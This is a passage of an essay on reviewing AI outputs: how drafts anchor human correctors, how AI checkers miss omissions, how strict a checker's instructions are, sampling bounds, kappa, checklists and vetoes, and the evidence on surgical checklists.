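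### How a draft influences the person correcting it

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even while adjusting it. It matters for AI review because most reviewers start from the AI's draft.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured the effect with 13 physicians at a hospital in Essen. In radiotherapy for bladder cancer, the bladder changes shape between scans, so software transfers the outline of the treatment area from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician corrects it. The experiment's draft outlines came from image-matching algorithms, two of them guided by organs that an AI tool had marked.

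Each physician corrected the same ten cases in three sessions, starting each time from a different algorithm's draft without knowing which algorithm had produced it. The researchers then examined 13 patches of outline where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and where nearby landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, showed the right position.

In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the patch with the worse draft was still less accurate after correction. On average, about 70% of a draft's error remained, so a line that started 10 mm out of place ended up about 7 mm out. The share remaining ranged from 43% for the most effective physician to 100% for the least effective. Physicians with at least two years' experience of drawing such outlines left 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than beginners, but those with more than four years were no better than those with two to four.

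Since the same physicians corrected different drafts of the same cases in random order, the drafts must have caused the difference. In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians made the larger correction to the worse draft, but their corrections were still too small. However, nobody drew the outlines from scratch, so the experiment can't show that the physicians would have done better without a draft.

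Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, made that comparison, though with only two oncologists. The oncologists first outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, then two months later corrected outlines that an AI system had drawn for the same patients. The researchers scored overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

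| Outline of the prostate | Overlap with the reference outline | Overlap between the two oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, uncorrected | 0.74 | – |
| AI draft, corrected | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.78 |

With the AI's draft, the oncologists agreed with each other more but were less accurate. But for the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the corrected drafts were mostly at least as accurate as the manual outlines. A draft therefore seems to reduce accuracy most where the right answer is hardest to see.

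Another explanation, suggested by Arjmandi and colleagues, is that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted outlines that were good enough. This has some support, because when the researchers replanned the treatment on each set of outlines, every plan met the hospital's criteria. The oncologists may also have taken less care by the second phase, since the manual outlines always came first.

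Whatever the cause, the rise in agreement is not necessarily a sign of higher quality. Two people who correct the same draft will agree partly because both have kept some of its errors.

### Judging before seeing the draft

To avoid anchoring on the AI system's answers, the reviewer can first answer the questions that matter from the source material and record her answers. The AI system answers the same questions without seeing hers. She then compares the two sets item by item, returns to the source wherever they differ, and notes which answer was right.

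For a discharge letter, she might write "bisoprolol 2.5 mg, allergic to penicillin, blood test in two weeks" from the chart before opening the AI's draft. If the draft gives 5 mg, she has a definite disagreement to resolve, whereas she might have missed a plausible but wrong dose if she had only read the draft. She may still drop a correct answer in favour of the AI's wrong one, but the record will show that she did, so the organisation can count how often it happens. The comparison won't reveal an error that she and the AI have both made, for instance because the chart is wrong.

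Judging before seeing the AI's draft repeats some of the work that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a letter by hand. Writing 200 of them before looking at the drafts would take her over 33 hours, and the drafts would save her no time. If she instead notes only the doses, allergies and follow-up beforehand, at a minute per letter, this takes three hours and 20 minutes. It therefore makes sense to judge first only on the items where a failure would be critical, and to read the draft in the ordinary way for everything else.

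A reviewer can't note down the right answer to a programming task in a minute, but she can write down what the program should return for three or four inputs, including an awkward one. For a summary of a clinical trial, she can look up the main result and the number of patients before reading the AI's version.

### Slowing reviewers down

Another approach is to leave the draft in front of reviewers but make it harder to skim. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment in which Accenture, a consulting firm, tested this with MIT. Chakraborty was Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Fortune published the article as a sponsor's commentary.

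The participants, 140 research professionals at Accenture, had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw highlights on correct passages, possible errors and possible omissions. Another saw only the error and omission highlights, and a third saw plain text. Full highlighting helped people detect errors and omissions but slowed them down. Chakraborty considers the partial version the best balance. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* likewise reports that some friction increased accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken.

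The experiment is often a poor guide to the effect of friction alone, because the highlights both interrupted readers and showed them where to look. Someone who found an error under a highlight may have found it because of the hint. Separating the two effects would have required a group that had to slow down without hints, for example by waiting before accepting each paragraph.

Chakraborty gives no detection rates and doesn't report how people did on errors that had no highlight. This matters because a real tool will fail to highlight some errors, and readers may assume that text without a highlight is correct. In a hypothetical case, reviewers find 68% of errors unaided. With highlights, they find 90% of the errors the tool marks but only 40% of the rest. The tool then improves on unaided review only if it marks more than 56% of the errors. An organisation can measure how highlights affect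 its own reviewers by planting errors and leaving some of them unmarked.

Reviewers' own impressions won't resolve the question, because the three groups in the experiment gave similar answers when asked whether they were now more aware of which errors to look for.

An extra step that applies only to rejections discourages reviewers from rejecting, as the typing did in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so it should apply to approvals too.

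### A second reviewer

Without a checklist, the physicists who tested the RPA found 68% of planted errors on average and missed 32%. If two of them reviewed every plan and their misses were independent, about 10% of errors (0.32 × 0.32) would get past both. Together they would find about 90%, slightly more than the 88% that single physicists found with the checklist. A third physicist would raise the figure to 97%.

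Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer finds 96% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still finds 68% overall, but two reviewers together find nearly all of the obvious errors and 64% of the subtle ones, or 82% overall. In the extreme case, everyone finds the same 68% and the second reviewer adds nothing. The RPA's developers saw something close to this when all four physicists failed to notice that a target outline was missing from ten slices.

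A shared draft makes the problem worse. Guberina and colleagues merged 13 physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus, which retained about 62% of the draft's error, compared with 70% for the average physician. The difference was not statistically significant. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but these physicians had mostly erred in the direction of the same draft. **Second reviewers should therefore start from the source, not from the first reviewer's corrected draft**, and reviewers should give their answers before they talk to each other.

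Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs and either can raise a flag, the pair wrongly flags about 10%. Among 950 correct outputs, false alarms rise from 48 to 93. Requiring both reviewers to flag an output would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would lower the detection rate to 46% if their misses were independent.

Reviewers' time is usually better spent checking different things than repeating the same check. *Quality control quantification* estimates that a physicist's plan review alone would have missed 37% of past radiotherapy incidents, compared with 3% for seven kinds of check used together. Three physicists who each caught 63% could in theory catch 95% between them, but only if their misses were independent. That is much less plausible for three people doing the same job than for checks that look at different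 things.

One person could check the figures in an AI output against their sources while another looks only for anything a user would misunderstand. The scenario teams in Porter and colleagues' experiment divided their work similarly.

### AI systems as proofreaders

A second AI system can check reports faster than a second person. When given examples, DeepSeek-R1 found more planted errors than the residents did. It took about a minute and a half per report, while the fastest radiologist took nearly two minutes. On reports from two other hospitals, it found 95% of the errors.

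Shen and colleagues also ran it on 800 real reports that nobody had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists judged 117 of those flags (56.5%) correct. The share was higher in the experiment, where 54 of 59 flags were correct, mostly because errors are less common in real reports. The radiologists considered 17 of the 90 false alarms useful anyway, for example because they suggested a clearer conclusion.

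The model found 117 errors that would otherwise have waited for a busy senior colleague, which is a benefit. But 56.5% is not a detection rate, and it doesn't measure how many errors the model missed. The study also compared the model with radiologists working separately, so it doesn't show what radiologists do when they have the model's flags, or whether they then read the unflagged reports less carefully. People had written these reports, so the model was not checking the work of a similar system.

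AI checkers can do much worse on long documents. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, then had two open-weight models review them. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results reported 2.25. The models mentioned 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22% when instructed to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures.

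The instruction nearly doubled detection and took almost no effort to add, much as a short instruction produced most of the improvement among Braz and colleagues' human reviewers. But the models still missed 78% of the errors. They also gave about the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to papers that human reviewers had clearly accepted, and half of the reviews written from text alone commented on figures that the models had not received.

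Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, were well behind the best available when the study appeared, so newer ones may do considerably better. Alharbi had no human reviewers look for the same 145 errors, and people reading a long paper for its general merit might well miss most of them too. The study is mainly evidence that a reviewer can produce a fluent, detailed review without checking anything.

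### Checking for what is missing

An output can also fail by leaving something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI checkers notice omissions in clinical notes. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, prompted the work, but the test notes did not come from them. The researchers took reference notes, most of them written by clinicians, and corrected them against the transcripts. They then built 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one contained a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

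The checker received the consultation transcript and scored each note. Across eight ways of setting up the checker, the flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the request, letting several checkers vote and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the checkers usable for finding omissions.

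According to the researchers, "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to examine. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the transcript and then decided whether each one was in the note. In effect, it wrote a checklist from the source and completed it. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and giving a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. This supports answering items one by one more directly than any of the experiments on people do, although the result may not apply to people.

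DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Without examples, it found three of the 12 planted omissions in the radiology reports, and with examples it found all 12. These omissions were easier to find because the missing finding was still present in another section of the same report.

Even the improved checkers miss most omissions:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it wrongly flags |
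|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 100 notes in 1,000 have an omission. The single prompt finds 37 of them and raises about 56 false alarms. The method with separate steps finds 25 and raises about 24 false alarms. Each of its flags identifies the missing fact, which makes it much quicker to verify. Both methods fail if the fact also appears somewhere else in the note. Fox and colleagues also found that the thresholds they set on their test notes did not work on notes from real products, so a hospital would have to calibrate the checker on its own notes.

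Physicians may be better suited to finding omissions. The same paper cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. It would make sense for the AI to look for statements that the transcript contradicts, and for the clinician, who was in the room, to consider what the note should contain before she reads it.

### How strict the checker is

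The number of errors that an AI checker reports depends heavily on how its instructions define an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in a companion study, *One note in three*, which examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Fox works at a company called Composo, but the study doesn't evaluate any of its authors' products.

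One AI model searched the notes for possible errors and flagged 5,898 that it considered important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31% of the notes contained at least one. Some were serious. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible, and two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

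For a fifth of the notes, the researchers then changed only the instruction. In the strict version, they told the model to reject a suspected error if it could defend the note at all. In the lenient version, they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before signing.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
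| Gentler model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The "harsher" model is harsher on the suspected errors, so it lets more notes pass. Changing its instruction raised the share of suspected errors it upheld by 70 percentage points, while adding the second model and the tiebreak raised the share by one point. An organisation that buys three AI checkers but leaves the definition of an error vague is therefore misspending its money. None of the four rows is the true error rate, because each applies a different standard, and the purpose of the specification is to set that standard.

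The same uncertainty affects claims by companies that sell scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, in which a vendor's research team assessed its product on 385 consultations. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI's notes (about 24), and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% (about 94).

The other 70 notes might contain errors the clinicians missed or points they considered too minor to count, or they might be false alarms. The vendor benefits if readers believe the lower figure, although it published both. According to Fox and colleagues, none of the vendor evaluations they cite discloses the instructions and methods behind its numbers, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluations using their own standard.

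Asking clinicians to confirm an AI's flags may not resolve the question either. In the census, two clinicians judged 46 flagged errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld and which it had rejected. They accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Perhaps nearly all of them were genuine, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who are asked to check flags may simply tend to accept them. An organisation could find out which by mixing in a few flags that it knows to be false.

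### Errors that the AI and its checker share

An AI checker helps least when it has the same weaknesses as the system it checks. In AI-written clinical notes, for example, three audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors, and omissions are also the hardest errors for AI checkers to detect. Having several checkers vote does not help when all of them miss the same error.

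The shared weakness can also mislead an organisation about how common each type of error is. In the census, omissions made up only 23% of the errors the AI panel upheld. The panel upheld 6% of the suspected omissions but 25% of the suspected fabrications, partly because a model can check whether a statement appears in a transcript more easily than it can judge whether a note needed to include it. A hospital that relied on such a panel alone might conclude that its scribe rarely leaves out anything important.

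Using the same model for several jobs creates a similar risk. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the planted errors, served as one of the two reviewers and then judged whether the reviews had found them. With text alone and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral found 18% of the errors and Qwen, the other reviewer, found 11%. Pixtral may be the better reviewer, or it may just be better at finding the kinds of error it proposes. Alharbi rechecked 63 of Pixtral's judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. That supports the marking, but it doesn't show whether the choice of errors favoured Pixtral.

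In the census, the model that searched for errors was also the stricter member of the panel. It showed no obvious bias towards its own suggestions, since it rejected 91% of them. But the panel could not consider an error that this model had not suggested, even if the other company's model might easily have recognised it.

Using a checker from a different developer and giving it the source material along with the draft are reasonable precautions, but neither guarantees that the checker's blind spots differ from those of the model that wrote the draft. To find out, a person has to compare some of the outputs the checker passed with the source, preferably without knowing that they passed.

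## Choosing how many outputs to check and reaching a verdict

Few organisations can afford to have a person read everything an AI system produces, so someone has to choose which outputs to check and then turn the reviewers' answers into a verdict on a single output, a batch or the whole system. Careful reviewers can't make up for a bad choice at either step.

### Random, high-risk and low-confidence outputs

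Random sampling gives every output the same chance of being chosen, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate among the unread outputs. But it is an inefficient way to find errors. If one letter in 100 contains a serious mistake, a reviewer has to read about 100 letters to find one.

Reviewers who sample by risk concentrate on outputs where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm, such as discharge letters for patients on blood thinners. They usually find more serious errors per hour this way, but the error rate they measure applies only to the risky outputs. The method also depends on someone recognising the risk beforehand.

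In sampling by confidence, the AI system or a second one gives each output a confidence score, and people read the outputs with the lowest scores. This works only if wrong outputs tend to get low scores. If the system misreads a dose and gives the result a high score, nobody checks it.

An organisation can combine these methods as long as it estimates the errors in each group separately before adding them. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 AI-drafted letters, 200 of them about high-risk drugs. Reviewers check all 200 and find 16 errors, then check a random 100 of the other 1,800 and find two. Two in 100 suggests about 36 errors among the 1,800. Adding the 16 gives an estimate of 52 errors in 2,000 letters, or 2.6%. Dividing the 18 errors found by the 300 letters checked would overstate the rate at 6%.

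Outputs that an AI system has discarded need sampling too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used votes from three language models to find research papers in which people had judged long AI-written texts. The models accepted 3,620 papers as about long texts, but rejected 1,729 of them for having no human evaluation. The researchers read a random 50 of these rejected papers and found that three had one. This suggests that the models wrongly rejected about 100 papers, though a sample of 50 is compatible with anything from about 20 to 290. The sample can't reveal mistakes among the 4,788 papers that the models had already rejected as not about long texts.

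### How much a clean sample proves

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, used both confidence scores and random sampling. Their company's AI system extracts information from clinical trial protocols, the long documents that set out how a trial must run. They needed a set of correct answers to measure the system's accuracy, so they had a human expert and two language models each propose answers for 23 protocols. Another model then chose or rewrote the final answers and gave each a confidence score from 0 to 100.

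Two experts split the 40 lowest-scoring answers between them and confirmed 35. Both also checked 24 answers drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that the answers were about as accurate as those from a fully manual process with two independent annotators.

Twenty-four correct answers are weak evidence for that. If a share p of the answers is wrong, one random answer is right with probability 1 − p, and n random answers are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

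95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 answers, this gives 11.7%, so the true error rate outside the low-confidence group could still be close to the 12.5% that the experts rejected within it.

The formula holds only if reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they find only some, the correct limit is the formula's result divided by their detection rate. The last column below uses 68%, the rate at which the RPA's physicists found planted errors without a checklist.

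| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers find every error | Upper limit if they find 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

An organisation must check 299 outputs and find no errors to claim an error rate under 1%, or 440 if its reviewers find only 68% of errors. Both of Babaeipour's experts checked each of the 24 answers. If each expert found 68% of errors and their misses were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 13%, but if they missed the same errors, it would be 17%. Nobody measured what share of errors the experts detect, and Babaeipour and colleagues cite experts' oversights in such dense documents as a reason for using AI.

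The results also do not establish that the confidence scores were useful. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, and the five rejected answers fell at random among the 64 that the experts checked, all five would still land in the low-confidence group about one time in 12.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups within it. If only 12 of 299 letters followed telephone consultations, the upper limit for those letters is 22%, whatever the limit for letters in general. A hospital that wants a tighter limit for them has to sample them separately.

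The team must fix the sample size before it starts, because the formula no longer holds if it keeps adding outputs until the figures look good enough. If it finds one error in 299 outputs, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. To claim a rate under 1%, it would have needed to check 473 outputs and find no more than one error. Researchers seldom calculate sample sizes. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used a power analysis, which works out beforehand how many cases a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The papers' samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 outputs.

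Even a true error rate of 1% means 20 faulty letters in 2,000, and sampling doesn't show which 20. If a wrong dose could kill someone, a person or a program has to check the dose in every letter.

### Agreement and kappa

When two reviewers check the same outputs, the share on which they agree can make them look more consistent than they are. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, had two people judge 60 answers from a marketing chatbot. Neither could see what the chatbot's automated checks had decided. They agreed on 50 answers, or 83.3%. The published agreement figures imply the following counts:

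| | Second reviewer accepted | Second reviewer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepted | 46 | 2 |
| First reviewer rejected | 8 | 4 |

The first reviewer accepted 80% of the answers and the second accepted 90%. If they had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would both have accepted 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both rejected 2% (0.2 × 0.1). Chance alone would therefore produce 74% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

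kappa = (83.3 − 74) / (100 − 74) = 0.359

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.359 counts as "fair". With only 60 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

The table is more informative than either summary. The reviewers both rejected only four of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejected. The high overall agreement comes mostly from answers that neither rejected, so it is weak evidence that these reviewers can find bad answers.

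Kappa also depends on how common the bad answers are. If each reviewer had accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 83.3% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.67. Comparing the kappas of two review teams can therefore be misleading if one team works on much better outputs. Teams can avoid this problem by publishing the four counts.

Neither measure shows whether the reviewers were right. The second reviewer's kappa with the automated checks was zero, because this reviewer rejected 10% of the answers that passed the checks and 10% of those that failed. But 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which a reviewer can't detect by reading the text. The reviewer and the checks were testing for different things, so both could have been correct.

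Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong. Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times column that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree very consistently. Tallam also describes an experiment in which crowdworkers saw a model's suggestions while labelling texts. They worked no faster, but they became more confident and their labels moved towards the suggestions. When researchers then tested the model against those labels, it scored higher, although it had not improved.

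Agreement between reviewers is worth measuring because two reviewers who give opposite verdicts on the same question can't both be right, though planted errors are a better test of whether reviewers are correct. Yet only 46% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read reported agreement, and about 30% explained how disagreements were resolved.

Those figures may still be an improvement. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier count in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found agreement figures in 12 of 44 papers (27%) on summaries of long texts. The three counts cover different kinds of paper, so they don't establish a trend.

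Mei and colleagues report agreement inconsistently. Their methods section gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes/no questions, but the paragraph they offer other researchers as a template gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise.

### Variation and bias between reviewers

Suppose a research summary deserves 6 out of 10. If three reviewers give it 4, 6 and 8, their scores vary widely but the average is right. If all three give it 8, they agree perfectly but are two points too high. Adding similar reviewers makes the average more reliable in the first case but doesn't correct the shared bias in the second.

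Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, measured variation and bias separately. A scientific paper usually goes to a few reviewers, and a different few might well reach a different decision. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, two independent committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of the papers. Liu and colleagues estimate from that experiment's reviews that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a large pool would raise.

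They used AI to split past reviews into single criticisms, keep those that someone could check against the paper, and group similar ones into checklist questions. One question was whether a paper compared its method with adequate alternatives. To decide how broad the questions should be, they chose the 100-item version, on which reviewers of the same paper overlapped much more than reviewers of different papers.

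The reviewers in the main test were AI agents. For each of 30 NeurIPS papers, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of 49 agents working without a checklist and used that average as the target. They then calculated how far the scores of smaller committees would be from the target, using the mean squared error, which is the variance of the committee's score plus the square of its bias.

| Committee | No checklist | Conference's official checklist | New checklist |
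|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Four agents | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Variance shrinks in proportion to the number of reviewers while bias stays the same, so the two can be estimated separately from these errors. The variance of a single agent's score was about 0.15 with either checklist, compared with 0.82 without one. The squared bias was about 0.06 for the new checklist and 0.10 for the official one. The new checklist therefore improved on the official one by adding less bias, not by making agents more consistent. Committees of about ten agents did as well without a checklist, and five agents were enough on papers from another conference, ICLR.

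This test measures bias as distance from the average score of agents without a checklist, so that group's bias is zero by definition. If the checklist led agents to a real flaw that most of the others had overlooked, their lower scores would count as bias. The design also explains some of the fall in variance. Each agent without a checklist focused on a different group of concerns, to imitate the narrow attention of human reviewers, while the agents with a checklist all worked through the same items.

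Liu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which 20 people each ranked three papers without a checklist and three with one that a language model had already filled in. Without the checklist, participants ordered 48% of pairs differently from the conference, which is close to what guessing would produce. With it, they ordered 22% differently. Both variance and squared bias fell. But participants saw the model's answers as well as its questions, so the experiment can't show how much completing the checklist themselves would have helped. The conference's order also came from earlier reviewers' judgements and doesn't measure which paper is right.

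A checklist that makes reviewers more consistent can therefore make their verdicts fairer, because each verdict depends less on who reviews the output. But it may also lead all of them to miss the same things, as a shared AI draft seems to have done with Arjmandi's oncologists.

### Fixed rules and overall impressions

Once reviewers have answered the items, someone can reach a verdict by combining the answers with a fixed rule or by forming an overall impression. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, mostly for predictions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which experts and mechanical rules predicted or diagnosed the same things about people's health or behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did clearly better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the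 studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Research on job interviews supports the same conclusion. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interview scores correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. The difference is large, but structure changes the questions as well as the scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

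Finding errors is only partly like prediction. To predict whether a patient will relapse, an expert has to weigh many weak clues, and a rule helps by giving each clue the same weight in every case. A reviewer checking a dose against the chart only has to see whether the two match. If the reviewer misses an error, no rule for combining answers can recover it. Statistical rules also usually get their weights from past cases with known outcomes, while the writer of a review rubric generally has to choose them.

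Diagnosis is closer to error-finding, and the advantage of rules is less clear there. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules were rarely better than clinicians' judgement. Missing fewer diagnoses generally meant correctly ruling out less disease, much like the trade-off between detection rate and specificity. The studies tested rules on their own, so clinicians who use a rule to support their judgement might do better or worse.

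Some evidence from the review of AI outputs also counts against rules. Translation researchers found that reviewers' overall scores worked better than scores calculated from the errors the same reviewers had highlighted. The overall scores may have reflected faults that the marking scheme didn't capture, or accounted for the combined effect of several small errors better than the formula did.

The case for a fixed rule is strongest when an output has many small defects and several reviewers must decide consistently whether it is good enough. An overall impression is more useful for catching problems the checklist left out. If reviewers record both, they could hold back an output that passed the rule but left a bad impression. They would not release an output that failed a critical item, however good their impression of it. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on AI outputs.

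### When one item should decide

In an average, good answers can make up for bad ones, so a critical failure, such as the chatbot's missing deadline, should block an output whatever its total score.

Babaeipour and colleagues' scoring shows that a high average can hide a serious error. They scored six categories of information and weighted each item within its category. A trial's main objectives count for a quarter of the general information category. If an AI system got those entirely wrong and everything else right, it would score 75% for that category and 100% for the other five, an average of about 96%. The researchers sensibly used these scores to compare systems, but a trial team that accepted any record scoring over 95% would accept this one.

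Maiorano's release procedure instead tests each new version of the chatbot on five measures and rejects it if any measure falls below 70% of its target. The first two versions tested completed every task, kept track of every conversation and passed 97% of the safety tests, but only half of the answers that needed a source gave one. Those four percentages average 87%, but the procedure rejected both versions because the target for sources was 80%, which made the minimum 56%.

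Maiorano reports that without the measure for sources, the procedure would have approved two severe failures. This illustrates how a veto works, but it is weak evidence that the veto was right, because the procedure had classed the failures as severe using that same measure, and there were no outside users for them to harm.

A veto also needs limits that match how much harm a failure could cause. Under the 70% rule, Maiorano's procedure rejects a version outright for safety only if it passes fewer than 66.5% of the safety tests. A version that fails 30% of them goes to engineers for a decision. That may be acceptable for a marketing chatbot, but a medical chatbot would need a much stricter limit.

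Anyone who writes such a rule should try it on cases with a known verdict, because a mistake in the rule will recur every time it applies. Maiorano's published pseudocode treats a higher figure as better on every measure. Applied to response time, where lower is better, it would reject or hold every version that was fast enough. The real procedure evidently worked differently, since it approved 36 of 38 test runs.

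A majority vote can override one reviewer's veto. Majority voting was the most common way of resolving reviewers' disagreements in the papers Mei and colleagues read that explained their method. If three reviewers each find 68% of errors and their misses are independent, at least one of them will find 97% of errors, but a majority will flag only 76%. A majority also raises fewer false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of sound outputs by mistake, a majority will wrongly flag fewer than 1%, while at least one reviewer will wrongly flag about 14%.

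If a single reviewer objects to a factual item, someone can check the objection against the source instead of putting it to a vote. Tallam argues that the institution, not a majority of hired reviewers, should settle disagreements about policy, such as whether a chatbot should offer a refund before it tries to fix the problem.

Every additional critical requirement leads reviewers to block some correct answers. The specification for the council's insulation grant has four. A reviewer who wrongly fails each of them only 2% of the time would block about 8% of correct answers, if those mistakes are independent. The council should therefore keep its list of critical requirements short, and have a second person check each blocked answer against the scheme rules before anyone rewrites it.

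## How checklists turn into box-ticking, and how to notice

Rules for reaching a verdict are useless if the answers they combine don't come from real checks. Box-ticking means recording a check without doing it, or doing the check with no effect on the outcome. The best measurements of box-ticking come from surgery, because thousands of hospitals adopted much the same checklist within a few years and researchers have since observed and filmed staff using it.

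### Three studies of the surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its 19 items include having the team confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and having a nurse confirm that the count of sponges and needles is complete.

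*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients' outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. No hospital went without the checklist for comparison, so other changes made at the same time could explain some of the improvement. The researchers had told each hospital about weaknesses in its care, visited every site and helped train the staff.

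A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before the change with the three months after.

The third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015) by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, was a randomised stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the new procedure and chance decides the order. The groups were five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and they switched to the checklist three to four weeks apart.

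| Study | Before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 2,263 procedures | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The studies counted complications differently, so the rates in different rows are not comparable.

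The Ontario result rules out an effect as large as the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study, but not a smaller one. Its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The Ontario patients also had less to gain, since about 60% had day surgery, compared with about 10% in the WHO study.

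The Norwegian figures in the table leave out 820 procedures in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. With those included, the complication rate fell by 7.5 percentage points, from 19.9% to about 12.4%. This is the fairer comparison, because teams may skip the checklist in the most difficult cases. It also implies a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 procedures, well below the original 19.9%. Either a partly completed checklist helps, or something other than the checklist caused part of the improvement. The mix of operations may have contributed, since orthopaedic surgery rose from 33% of procedures before the change to 55% of those with a full checklist. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist.

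### Did the checklist fail, or did staff not carry it out?

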